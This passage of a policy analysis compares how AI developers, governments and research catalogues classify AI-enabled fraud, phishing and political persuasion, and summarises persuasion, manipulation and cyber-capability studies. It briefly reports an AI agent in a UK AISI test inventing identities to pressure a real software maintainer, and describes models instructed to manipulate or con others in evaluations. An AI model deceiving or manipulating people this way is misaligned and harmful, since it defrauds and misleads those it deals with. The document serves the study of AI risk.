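Meta repeated the test in July for a model that outside developers can build on. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the new model a score of 5.1, compared with 13.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. These scores are hard to interpret. Meta says it used openly available models for comparison because closed ones refuse so often, but the chart shows three closed models. The report also gives no score for the earlier Muse Spark, so readers can't tell whether Meta's models are getting better at deceiving people.

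In the same report, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the High level for cybersecurity before safeguards. The evidence was about hacking. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking challenges, the model solved 92.9% on the first try, up from 65.4% for its predecessor. Meta again acknowledged that conversational skill is not the main limit on fraud.

Newer models may matter more for the rest of the scam operation. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Muse Wonder models as helping agents remember details and work through complex tasks. A scammer needs both abilities to keep up a false identity with hundreds of people for months.

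### Microsoft, Amazon and the industry consensus

The Frontier Model Forum set out its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Microsoft has four levels and mentions deception at the second lowest, Medium. A model reaches Medium if it helps a low-skilled attacker with "low-level spoofing, phishing, or social engineering attacks" by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets and planning. Those tasks must be "related to vulnerability exploitation", which suggests Microsoft is concerned with intrusions rather than false payment orders. The High level covers highly disruptive or destructive attacks, and its examples are unknown software flaws and complex malware.

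Microsoft counts phishing as a cyber risk, but a fairly minor one. In 2023, OpenAI similarly put scams and spear phishing at the Medium level of its persuasion category. But that category had two higher levels for more persuasive models, whereas Microsoft's cyber scale has no higher level for a model whose only dangerous skill is deceiving people, even if it is extraordinarily good at it.

Amazon's threshold is narrower. A model reaches it by helping a moderately skilled attacker "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need a new vulnerability, so even the phishing intrusion could fall outside Amazon's threshold.

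The Frontier Model Forum finds a consensus on two dangers: AI that helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. It lists five abilities that would be strong signs of either danger, including finding unknown flaws and writing complex malware, but not deceiving people. The Forum does list social engineering among the skills companies test. Its examples are persuading a victim to download a malicious attachment or to "divulge sensitive security information", both of which give an attacker a way into a system.

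The Forum's table of thresholds also includes Meta's fraud outcome, under a note that the table shows only thresholds "where there is consensus". No other company in the table has anything similar.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of frontier models. The laboratory treats cyber offense and "persuasion and manipulation" as separate risks. Its cyber tests are hacking challenges and autonomous attacks, from analysing a vulnerability to writing a working exploit. Its persuasion tests measure how far a model can shift opinions through dialogue, which is close to the aim of an influence campaign.

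Fraud belongs to neither. The laboratory has a further category called collusion, in which several AI agents use "deceptive strategies like social engineering and impersonation" to obtain money or sensitive information illegally. This is the closest match to the impersonation payment in any of these schemes, but it only covers fraud by more than one agent. It would include a video call in which three agents play the finance chief and two colleagues, but not one in which a single agent plays all three. Liu and colleagues updated five of the laboratory's seven risk areas in February 2026, but not collusion.

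The table uses the same labels as the one for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For Microsoft and Amazon, it covers only the cyber thresholds.

| Developer | Phishing intrusion | Impersonation payment | Investment scam | Influence campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Cybersecurity (stated) | Cybersecurity, if on a large scale (stated) | Cybersecurity, if on a large scale (stated) | Silent |
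| Microsoft | Cybersecurity, at Medium for help with phishing (stated) | Probably nowhere (inferred) | Silent | Silent |
| Amazon | Cybersecurity, only if the model also finds and exploits new flaws (inferred) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyber offense (inferred) | Collusion, if several agents take part (stated) | Collusion, if several agents take part (inferred) | Persuasion and manipulation (inferred) |

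Meta's framework covers large-scale scams but has no category for political manipulation, while OpenAI's legal framework covers political manipulation but doesn't mention scams. A model equally good at both could therefore raise concerns at each company for a different reason, and neither company would have to test for the other's concern.

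## Where do governments and international bodies place it?

Governments disagree as much as developers do about where deception belongs. The EU has separate categories for cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and a fraud against one company probably fits neither. The UK puts fraud in a research programme on crime. In the US, NIST lists phishing as a security risk but has no category for fraud. Only the EU's categories come with legal duties for developers. The others appear in research programmes, advice or descriptions.

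### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. Meta, whose framework treats scams as a cyber risk, declined to sign when the Code came out.

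CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories have to test their models rigorously for each risk, and normally also have to bring in independent outside evaluators.

The Code defines cyber offence as risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". Its examples are automated discovery of software flaws, exploit writing, operational use and attack scaling. OpenAI copied these almost unchanged into its legal framework, which probably explains why its cyber category is so technical.

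A phishing intrusion fits this definition if a model helps carry it out against many companies, though it may not count as "sophisticated". A campaign that steals passwords from ten thousand small firms is large, but each email may be simple. However, the definition also covers significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers, which a model arguably does when it writes fluent emails for criminals who don't speak the victim's language.

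The Code separately lists the abilities that can give rise to a systemic risk. Offensive cyber skills and the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" are different items, but the Code doesn't tie either to a particular risk. A developer can therefore count a model's skill at deception towards cyber offence risk without first deciding whether a phishing email is a cyberattack. The Code's rules for protecting developers' own systems cover phishing alongside malware and unpatched software, so it treats phishing as a security problem at least when the AI company is the target.

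### Who counts as a "large population"?

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, when it is aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Read literally, this excludes a scam against one pensioner, because she is a single person whose decisions are high-stakes only for her and her family.

The impersonation payment is slightly harder to place. The Arup employee could move US$25.6 million, but he thought he was following the finance chief's orders. The Singapore chief executive who authorised a $36.3 million transfer had more authority. The Code's glossary doesn't define "high-stakes decision-makers", but the definition of harmful manipulation also mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights, so the term is probably meant for people like ministers and judges.

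An investment scam that reaches thousands of people is a stronger candidate. "Large populations" could mean groups such as a country's voters, or just a lot of people. On the second reading, the scam fits the rest of the definition closely. The Code specifically mentions personalised targeting, conversations with many turns, and people who can't reasonably detect the influence. A scam in which someone poses as the victim's girlfriend over three months of chat would fit that description. The Code also mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics". Age is a protected characteristic in EU law, so scams aimed at older people might qualify on that ground too.

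The word "strategic" supports the narrower reading, as does OpenAI's version of the category, whose examples are all political. The Code's definition does not require a political aim, though. The phrase therefore probably excludes isolated frauds, but a developer would need a better argument to exclude industrial-scale fraud.

Fraud could also count as a fifth systemic risk. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the Code's examples include risks to economic security and risks from illegal or false content. But a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and criminals can commit a lot of fraud with older or smaller models. An agent that ran a whole scam by itself, from the first message to laundering the money, would be more likely to meet this condition.

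### Reporting a fraud to the EU

The Code's rules on serious incidents cover fraud more easily, because the deadlines depend on what harm occurred and not on which of the four risks it belongs to. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has a fixed time to send a first report to the EU's AI Office:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
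| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

If a signatory's model had helped the Arup fraudsters, the loss would presumably count as serious harm to property, because the employee made the transfers himself. The signatory would then have 15 days to report it. If the fraudsters had instead stolen his login details and made the same transfers themselves, that would have been a cybersecurity breach, which the signatory would have to report within five days. A shorter deadline for breaches is reasonable because an intruder may still be inside the victim's network, but stolen money also moves quickly, as it did in the Arup case.

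A developer may never find out that its model was used in a fraud. The Code has signatories check police and media reports for incidents, but these reports often don't name the software used. The Hong Kong government's account of the Arup case, for example, didn't name it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is not binding, but it gives governments a common reference. Its chapter on malicious use has separate sections on criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.

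Fraud appears mainly in the section on criminal activity, which covers criminals who use voice clones to pose as executives or relatives. That section also includes the use of fake voices to trick system administrators into giving up login details, even though this is a common way to start an intrusion. The manipulation section also mentions social engineering, and reproduces a phishing email generated by Heiding and colleagues' tool as an example of persuasive content. But most of the experiments in its table measure changes in opinion on subjects such as conspiracy theories and government policy, and none measures whether people hand over money or passwords. The experts acknowledge that their categories can overlap.

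A note in the cyberattack section excludes phishing and "other purely social-engineering attack vectors" from the section's scope. They appear in its table of threats only for comparison, although phishing is the threat for which the section has the best evidence that AI made a difference. The experts judge that AI is very likely to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025. They consider its contribution to the theft of data and credentials limited. They think AI contributed to the development of new attacks but was probably secondary to other causes.

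This affects how people read the section's main finding, that nobody yet knows whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. The finding is defensible for hacking, but a reader who assumes that "cyberattacks" includes phishing will apply it to phishing too and be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

The word "purely" leaves some doubt about whether the section covers all of the phishing intrusion. The section clearly covers the file theft and the ransomware. The email that made them possible is out of scope when considered alone, but perhaps in scope as part of the whole operation.

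The placement also affects which remedies readers find next to the problem. The section on fraud mostly covers ways to recognise fake content, such as watermarks and warning labels. These are only modestly effective even for that purpose. In one study, labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. Such measures would help little against an investment scam, where the messages would be just as false if a person had typed them. The section on cyberattacks describes how AI companies detect and block the accounts of known malicious actors, which seems at least as useful against scammers as against hackers.

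Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published its first report in July. In a passing example in the executive summary, the panel names six areas in which AI might help novices do harm: fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. It would be unfair to treat this list as a worked-out classification. Taken literally, it separates social engineering from both fraud and cybersecurity, but it is hard to say which cases of social engineering would fall outside the other two.

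The panel's longer discussions cover familiar topics. Its case study of dangerous cyber capabilities is about software flaws, including one that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Its case study of deepfakes is about elections and draws on a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries. The UN General Assembly mandated the panel to inform policy, not prescribe it, so the panel's placement of fraud does not bind developers.

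### NIST's generative AI profile

NIST's Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide published in July 2024, describes twelve risks. One is information security, which includes AI making attacks such as phishing, hacking and malware easier. The description does not require phishing to lead to an intrusion, so an email that only asks for card details seems to count as well.

None of the twelve risks is fraud. The impersonation payment is closest to information integrity, which covers false and misleading content. But NIST describes that risk mainly in terms of large-scale disinformation, so the category suits the influence campaign much better. The omission of fraud is a little surprising, since one of NIST's definitions of social engineering includes it. The reason may be that NIST wrote the profile to advise organisations on the AI they build or use, and a company that receives a call from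 an AI clone of its finance chief may not use AI at all.

The influence campaign's category is also more vulnerable to political change than phishing's. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guide that the profile supplements. A similar change to the profile would affect influence campaigns but not the placement of phishing.

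### The UK's separate teams

The research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separate strands for cyber misuse, criminal misuse and human influence, among others, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. AISI can test advanced models but cannot block their release.

The UK AI Security Institute treats fraud as part of criminal misuse. In 2025 it created a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* gives cybercrime, social engineering and impersonation scams as examples of criminal misuse. The impersonation payment and the investment scam therefore belong to this team, while the influence campaign would presumably go to the researchers who study human influence. The phishing intrusion could go to the criminal misuse team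 or the cyber team, because both deal with cybercrime.

The division looks administrative. It gives fraud its own staff, so fraud doesn't have to compete with software exploits for attention, and nobody needs to settle whether fraud is a kind of hacking. But each team may study only part of an attack. During an AISI test of hacking ability, an agent invented identities to press a software maintainer into approving its code. Researchers who study fraud or influence would probably have been better able to anticipate that.

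Having a team for fraud also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests models for it. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, has recommended that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) make fraud "an immediate priority for its misuse testing", according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce*. The recommendation suggests that fraud was not a priority at the time. Outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed, since AISI says in its agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive.

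### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. The framework distinguishes risks inherent in the technology from risks in how people use it. In the second group, it separates cyberattacks from crime. Its examples of AI-assisted cyberattacks include phishing emails and social engineering alongside password cracking and malicious code. BABL AI's *China Unveils Comprehensive AI Security Governance Framework at Cybersecurity Forum* lists fraud with the crimes, alongside terrorism.

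The Chinese committee, like NIST, counts phishing as a cyber risk, but it also has a separate category that fits investment scams and payments obtained through impersonation. The boundary between the two categories is uncertain, because "social engineering attacks" could include a call from a fake finance chief, and the committee didn't say whether an attack has to reach a computer.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says it builds on the first version and adds coverage of effects on the labour market and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The separation of cyberattacks from crime therefore probably carries over. Version 2.0 also keeps a strong focus on "information content risks", where the influence campaign would most obviously fit. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the committee rewrote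 its safety guidelines with technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

The most useful addition for fraud may be a rubric for grading risks, with which an official could rank a nationwide scam above a clumsy break-in at one company, whichever category each belongs to. The framework is guidance rather than law, but Carnegie calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body, so the framework's categories could well reappear in standards that companies have to follow. China also has a separate law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, so an AI framework has less need to cover fraud thoroughly.

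### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Academic researchers have tried to bring order to all these lists. For the MIT AI Risk Repository, Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 777 risks from 43 existing classifications in 2024 and sorted them into seven domains. The domain for malicious actors has three parts:

- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale
- cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm
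- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation

Slattery and colleagues define the fraud group by its purpose, gaining a personal advantage over other people. It includes impersonating someone for money, so both the impersonation payment and the investment scam fit. It also includes plagiarism and creating humiliating or sexual images. Because it covers both a student who hands in a chatbot's essay and a scam compound, the group is too broad to set a threshold for.

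The phishing intrusion is harder to classify. The ransomware fits the cyberattack group, whose definition centres on building cyber weapons such as malware, but the email is closer to targeted manipulation. Because the attacker wants a ransom, one could also argue that the whole operation is about personal advantage. The repository is a research tool and does not require anyone to test a model. It is useful here mainly as evidence that fraud appears often enough in other people's lists to need its own group, separate from hacking.

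### One intrusion under two schemes

"Stated", "inferred" and "silent" have the same meanings in this table as in those for developers' frameworks.

| Scheme | Phishing intrusion | Impersonation payment | Investment scam | Influence campaign | What the placement does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence, if large and sophisticated (inferred) | Probably none of the four risks (inferred) | Harmful manipulation, if on a large scale (inferred) | Harmful manipulation (inferred) | Supports binding duties to assess and test |
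| International AI Safety Report | Email outside the cyber section, the rest inside (inferred) | Criminal activity (stated) | Criminal activity and manipulation (inferred) | Manipulation (stated) | Description |
| NIST profile | Information security (stated) | Silent | Silent | Information integrity (stated) | Voluntary guidance |
| UK AISI | Cyber misuse or criminal misuse (inferred) | Criminal misuse (stated) | Criminal misuse (inferred) | Human influence (inferred) | Research and evaluation |
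| China's framework | Cyberattacks (stated in version 1.0) | Crime (inferred) | Crime (inferred) | Information content (inferred) | Guidance |
| MIT repository | Split between cyberattacks and fraud (inferred) | Fraud and scams (stated) | Fraud and scams (stated) | Influence at scale (stated) | Description |

The schemes differ largely because they classify by different criteria. NIST and TC260 classify by technique, so they group phishing with malware whatever the criminal's aim. The EU classifies by harm and requires the harm to be large, as do California and New York in their frontier AI laws. AISI's teams are divided roughly according to the responsibilities of the agencies they work with. Each approach suits its purpose. A security manager needs to know which techniques to block, while a regulator with limited staff needs to know which harms are large enough to act on.

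Because of these differences, two analysts could review the same incidents and report very different numbers of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Suppose an attacker uses a model to write an email that gets an accountant to type her password into a fake login page. The attacker does the rest without AI, and a week later ransomware shuts down her company. An analyst who follows NIST's profile would record an information security incident in which AI helped. An analyst who strictly applies the boundary in the International AI Safety Report would treat the email as separate from the cyberattack and find that AI contributed nothing to the attack.

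## Is deceiving one person the same hazard as persuading a population?

An investment scam and an influence campaign can both fall under harmful manipulation, a category in Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code of Practice, because both work by changing what people believe. But a scammer needs one person to act, while an influence campaign needs to change many people's minds.

| | Deceiving one person | Persuading a population |
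| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Someone who can send money or grant access | Anyone with a vote or an opinion |
| Speaker's identity | False, and essential to the scheme | Often false, but the argument may work anyway |
| Length of contact | From one call to several months | Usually minutes, repeated if people keep reading |
| Success | One act | A change of view that lasts until it matters |
| How harm adds up | Each loss is complete by itself | Small shifts matter only together |
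| Defences | Calling back, second approval, delayed payment | Warnings, rebuttal, removal of fake accounts |

Suppose a fraudster and a campaigner each write to 10,000 people and succeed with 1% of them. The fraudster has 100 victims, each of whom has lost money regardless of what happens to the other 99. The campaigner has switched 100 votes from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin between them by 200. That doesn't affect the result if the margin was 5,000, but if it was 150, everyone in the country, including the 9,900 people who ignored the message, gets a different government.

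A false identity also matters more in fraud than in political persuasion. An employee obeys a fake finance chief because of who he seems to be, but a political argument can persuade people even when they know it comes from an AI. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), AI shifted participants' views in experiments around recent elections in the US, Canada and Poland, even though they knew it would try to persuade them. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that the country people thought a model came from made no difference to how persuasive it was.

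### Political persuasion by chatbot

Most of the political experiments follow the same design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. Researchers report the difference in points between this group and a control group that had no persuasive chat.

The largest of these is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 issues. A conversation moved people by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43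 points.

Opinions of US presidential candidates were harder to change. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the shift also reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

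Chatbots also persuaded people more than a conventional campaign video did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested both on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a chat with one of four AI models raised it by 20.3. Some of that gap may come from time spent, since the video lasted a minute at most and the typical chat ran seven turns.

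*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The reason seems to be volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

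These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaigner who wants to swing an election therefore has to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep reaching them, while a fraudster only needs the deception to last until the victim sends the money.

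A real influence campaign would probably have less effect than these figures suggest, for two reasons. The participants were paid to chat about politics, which most people would rather not do. And a campaign that posts messages through fake accounts isn't holding conversations, which in the 2025 experiments were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Fraudsters also need to get people's attention, but a false identity helps, since an employee can't easily ignore a message that seems to come from her finance chief.

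### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google DeepMind extended this kind of experiment beyond politics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US (3,749), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762). They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, so persuading someone with relevant facts and sound reasons doesn't count.

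Each participant made a choice in one of three domains. In public policy, they supported or opposed a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective but more likely to cause side effects.

About a third of the participants read a set of one-sided cards instead of chatting with the model. Another third chatted with a model that was given a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and told not to deceive anyone. The rest chatted with a model that was given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. Chats lasted at least five exchanges. Everyone then stated their choice again and had two chances to act on it, one of which cost money.

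The percentages below come from the researchers' counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed what the model or the cards were promoting.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
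| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance, where it nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides. It was less effective in policy and least effective in health, where participants found it repetitive and the cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually convincing. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

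Behaviour changed much less than belief. The differences in donations and in all the health behaviours were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest financial result, the invested bonus, is hard to interpret. Participants, including those who had rejected the model's advice, put the money into whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so the result may show confidence in their own plan more than obedience.

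Results also varied by country. Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to act in the health and policy tasks, although fewer of them strengthened their existing views.

Akbulut and colleagues separate how often a model manipulates (propensity) from how well the manipulation works (efficacy). They measured propensity only in the policy domain, using another model to look for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. Yet the two models were almost equally effective in that domain. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the judging model was right on just 57% of a set of deliberately difficult examples.

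A developer who counts manipulative replies therefore learns something about how the model behaves but little about how many people it would persuade. The count would be even less useful for fraud, because a fake supplier who politely asks a company to update his bank details uses at most one of the eight techniques, a false promise.

The finance task is the closest of the three to an investment scam, but it lacks most of the features that make a scam work. The model appeared openly as part of an investment platform and didn't pretend to be a girlfriend or a friend. Participants risked only a small bonus the researchers had just given them. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need study, and King says audio, video and AI agents come next.

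### Does a persuasive model make a good fraudster?

If a model's score for political persuasion predicted its success at fraud, one test could cover both. The best evidence is from two studies in one paper. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same 14,779 UK adults. After a chat with an AI model, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

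But the versions of the chat that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The chats changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but signatures came mainly from people who did.

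The experiments show that the opinion score shouldn't replace measuring what people do, but they don't show that the two skills are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also worked about equally well on signatures, which leaves little variation for an opinion score to predict.

Two of the more successful strategies for getting signatures resemble tactics that scammers use. In one, the model led people through increasingly specific commitments, and in the other, it helped them plan exactly when and how they would act. An investment scammer, for example, coaches the victim through a small first deposit.

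Models can also persuade people to give money. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser ask for a donation to Save the Children. The model raised 14.7 pence more per person than the professionals did. However, giving a few pence to a well-known charity is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

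OpenAI used to run a test called MakeMePay that looked more like fraud. One model played a con artist and tried to get a payment from another model, which had been told it had just received $100. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's o1 got the money about 25% of the time before the company added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. The drop suggests that the test measured willingness as well as skill, since a model that refuses to con anyone will score badly however convincing it could be. The victim was also a model with no savings to lose, so the score is weak evidence of how a person would respond.

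MakeMePay was one of the persuasion tests that OpenAI dropped in 2025. Axios noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium risk by then. OpenAI's framework did not replace MakeMePay with another payment test. The closest alternative is Meta's set of simulated scams, which scores how plausible the attacker is rather than whether the victim pays.

None of these experiments measured political persuasion and success at fraud for the same model. There is some reason to think the two depend on different things. AI's advantage over debaters came from writing long, fast replies full of claims, which a scammer posing as a human has to avoid. The software in Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment outperformed its human counterparts with short, delayed messages. A scammer who poses as a finance chief to request a payment hardly needs to argue at all.

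### One category or two?

Supporters of a single manipulation category can point out that deceiving one person and persuading a population both require a model that adapts to the person it is talking to and wins their trust. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so their definition covers scams as well as dishonest political messages. People are also bad at spotting falsehoods in either setting. In the debater experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

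Tailoring barely helped in the political experiments but substantially raised the click rate in the German phishing trial, which weakens the argument from tailoring. Both operations can use the skill, but it matters much more to phishing. Gaining trust is probably a better example of a shared skill, since a model that people find pleasant to talk to has an advantage in both. Even so, what people trust may differ, because a campaigner needs them to trust the argument while a fraudster needs them to trust the speaker.

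The main argument for two categories concerns defences. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some of the 3,208 American participants saw a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's political views by about 48%. Also telling them which side the model would take made no significant further difference.

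That is a large effect for a few sentences, but a warning about chatbots only helps people who know they are talking to one. It would have done little for the Arup employee, who thought he was dealing with his colleagues. A rule about calling back before paying could have protected him, but it would be useless against an influence campaign because voters can't confirm an opinion by calling someone.

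Some defences do work against both scams and influence operations. Both rely on fake accounts, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that identity checks on messaging platforms may stop a persuasive model from reaching its targets. An AI developer can also look for both in its records of how customers use its models.

A category can contain more than one test. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons together without assuming that a model good at one is good at the other. One manipulation category would work just as well as two if developers tested fraud and political persuasion separately within it. But a developer might run only the political test, which is easier to design and has a large research literature behind it, and consider the whole category covered. Two categories make that mistake less likely, so they seem the better choice, even though they require deciding where some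 cases go.

### An official on the phone

The hardest of those cases is a senior official who believes an impersonator. Suppose a caller using a cloned voice of an allied defence minister persuades her to ground her country's air patrols for a night. The call resembles the impersonation payment in that it targets one person, relies on a false identity, takes ten minutes, seeks a single act, and would fail if she rang the real minister back. But the harm could fall on millions of people who never heard the caller.

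The EU Code would probably treat this as harmful manipulation, because its definition includes high-stakes decision-makers. That classification makes sense for judging how serious the call is, but it is less helpful for choosing a test. We can tell almost nothing about whether a model can pass for a particular minister from its ability to shift opinions on housing policy. A test of impersonation would be more informative, although an official with aides and secure phone lines should be harder to fool than a finance employee.

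What the caller asks for can change the category again. If he gets her password, the call becomes the first step of an intrusion. If he instead poses as a trusted adviser for a year and gradually changes her mind about a treaty, a test of political persuasion would be useful to a developer, because he is seeking a lasting change in her views. For the ten-minute call, it makes sense to test for targeted deception and to judge the severity by what the official controls.

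## Do tests of dangerous AI capabilities cover attacks on people?

AI developers extensively test whether their models can break into software, but rarely test whether the models can trick a person into giving an attacker access. The cyber tests that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in September 2026 all target computer systems. Meta does test phishing and scams, using other AI models as simulated victims.

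### What cyber tests measure

The classic test is *capture the flag*. Testers hide a string of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and read it. Grading is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. In other tests, the model looks for flaws in a program, turns a known flaw into a working attack (an exploit), or moves through a simulated company network. Some developers also use security quizzes, and uplift studies that compare people doing a task with and without AI.

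Capture-the-flag puzzles have become too easy for the best models. OpenAI says it has retired its own set for this reason in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and safeguards that came with the model. It now relies on harder tests such as ExploitGym, which has 869 real software flaws. The model gets a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to build an attack that reads a secret it has no permission to see. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser with almost no human guidance. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a build that lacked some protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

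Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers four cyber capability tests. All four are about finding or exploiting software flaws. In one, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit for an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts.

Tests like these cover much of the phishing intrusion after the employee has typed her password. They don't cover choosing her, writing the email, or replying when she asks whether it is genuine. They measure hardly any of the steps in the impersonation payment.

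Tests leave people out for good practical reasons. Testers usually run dangerous models in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no route to the internet, and a program can check a flag thousands of times a day. When the UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access, an agent invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer. But excluding people also removes one of an attacker's main options. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A real attacker who couldn't get through a company's software might phone its help desk instead, so a failure in the sandbox is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

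### Google DeepMind's attack-chain evaluation

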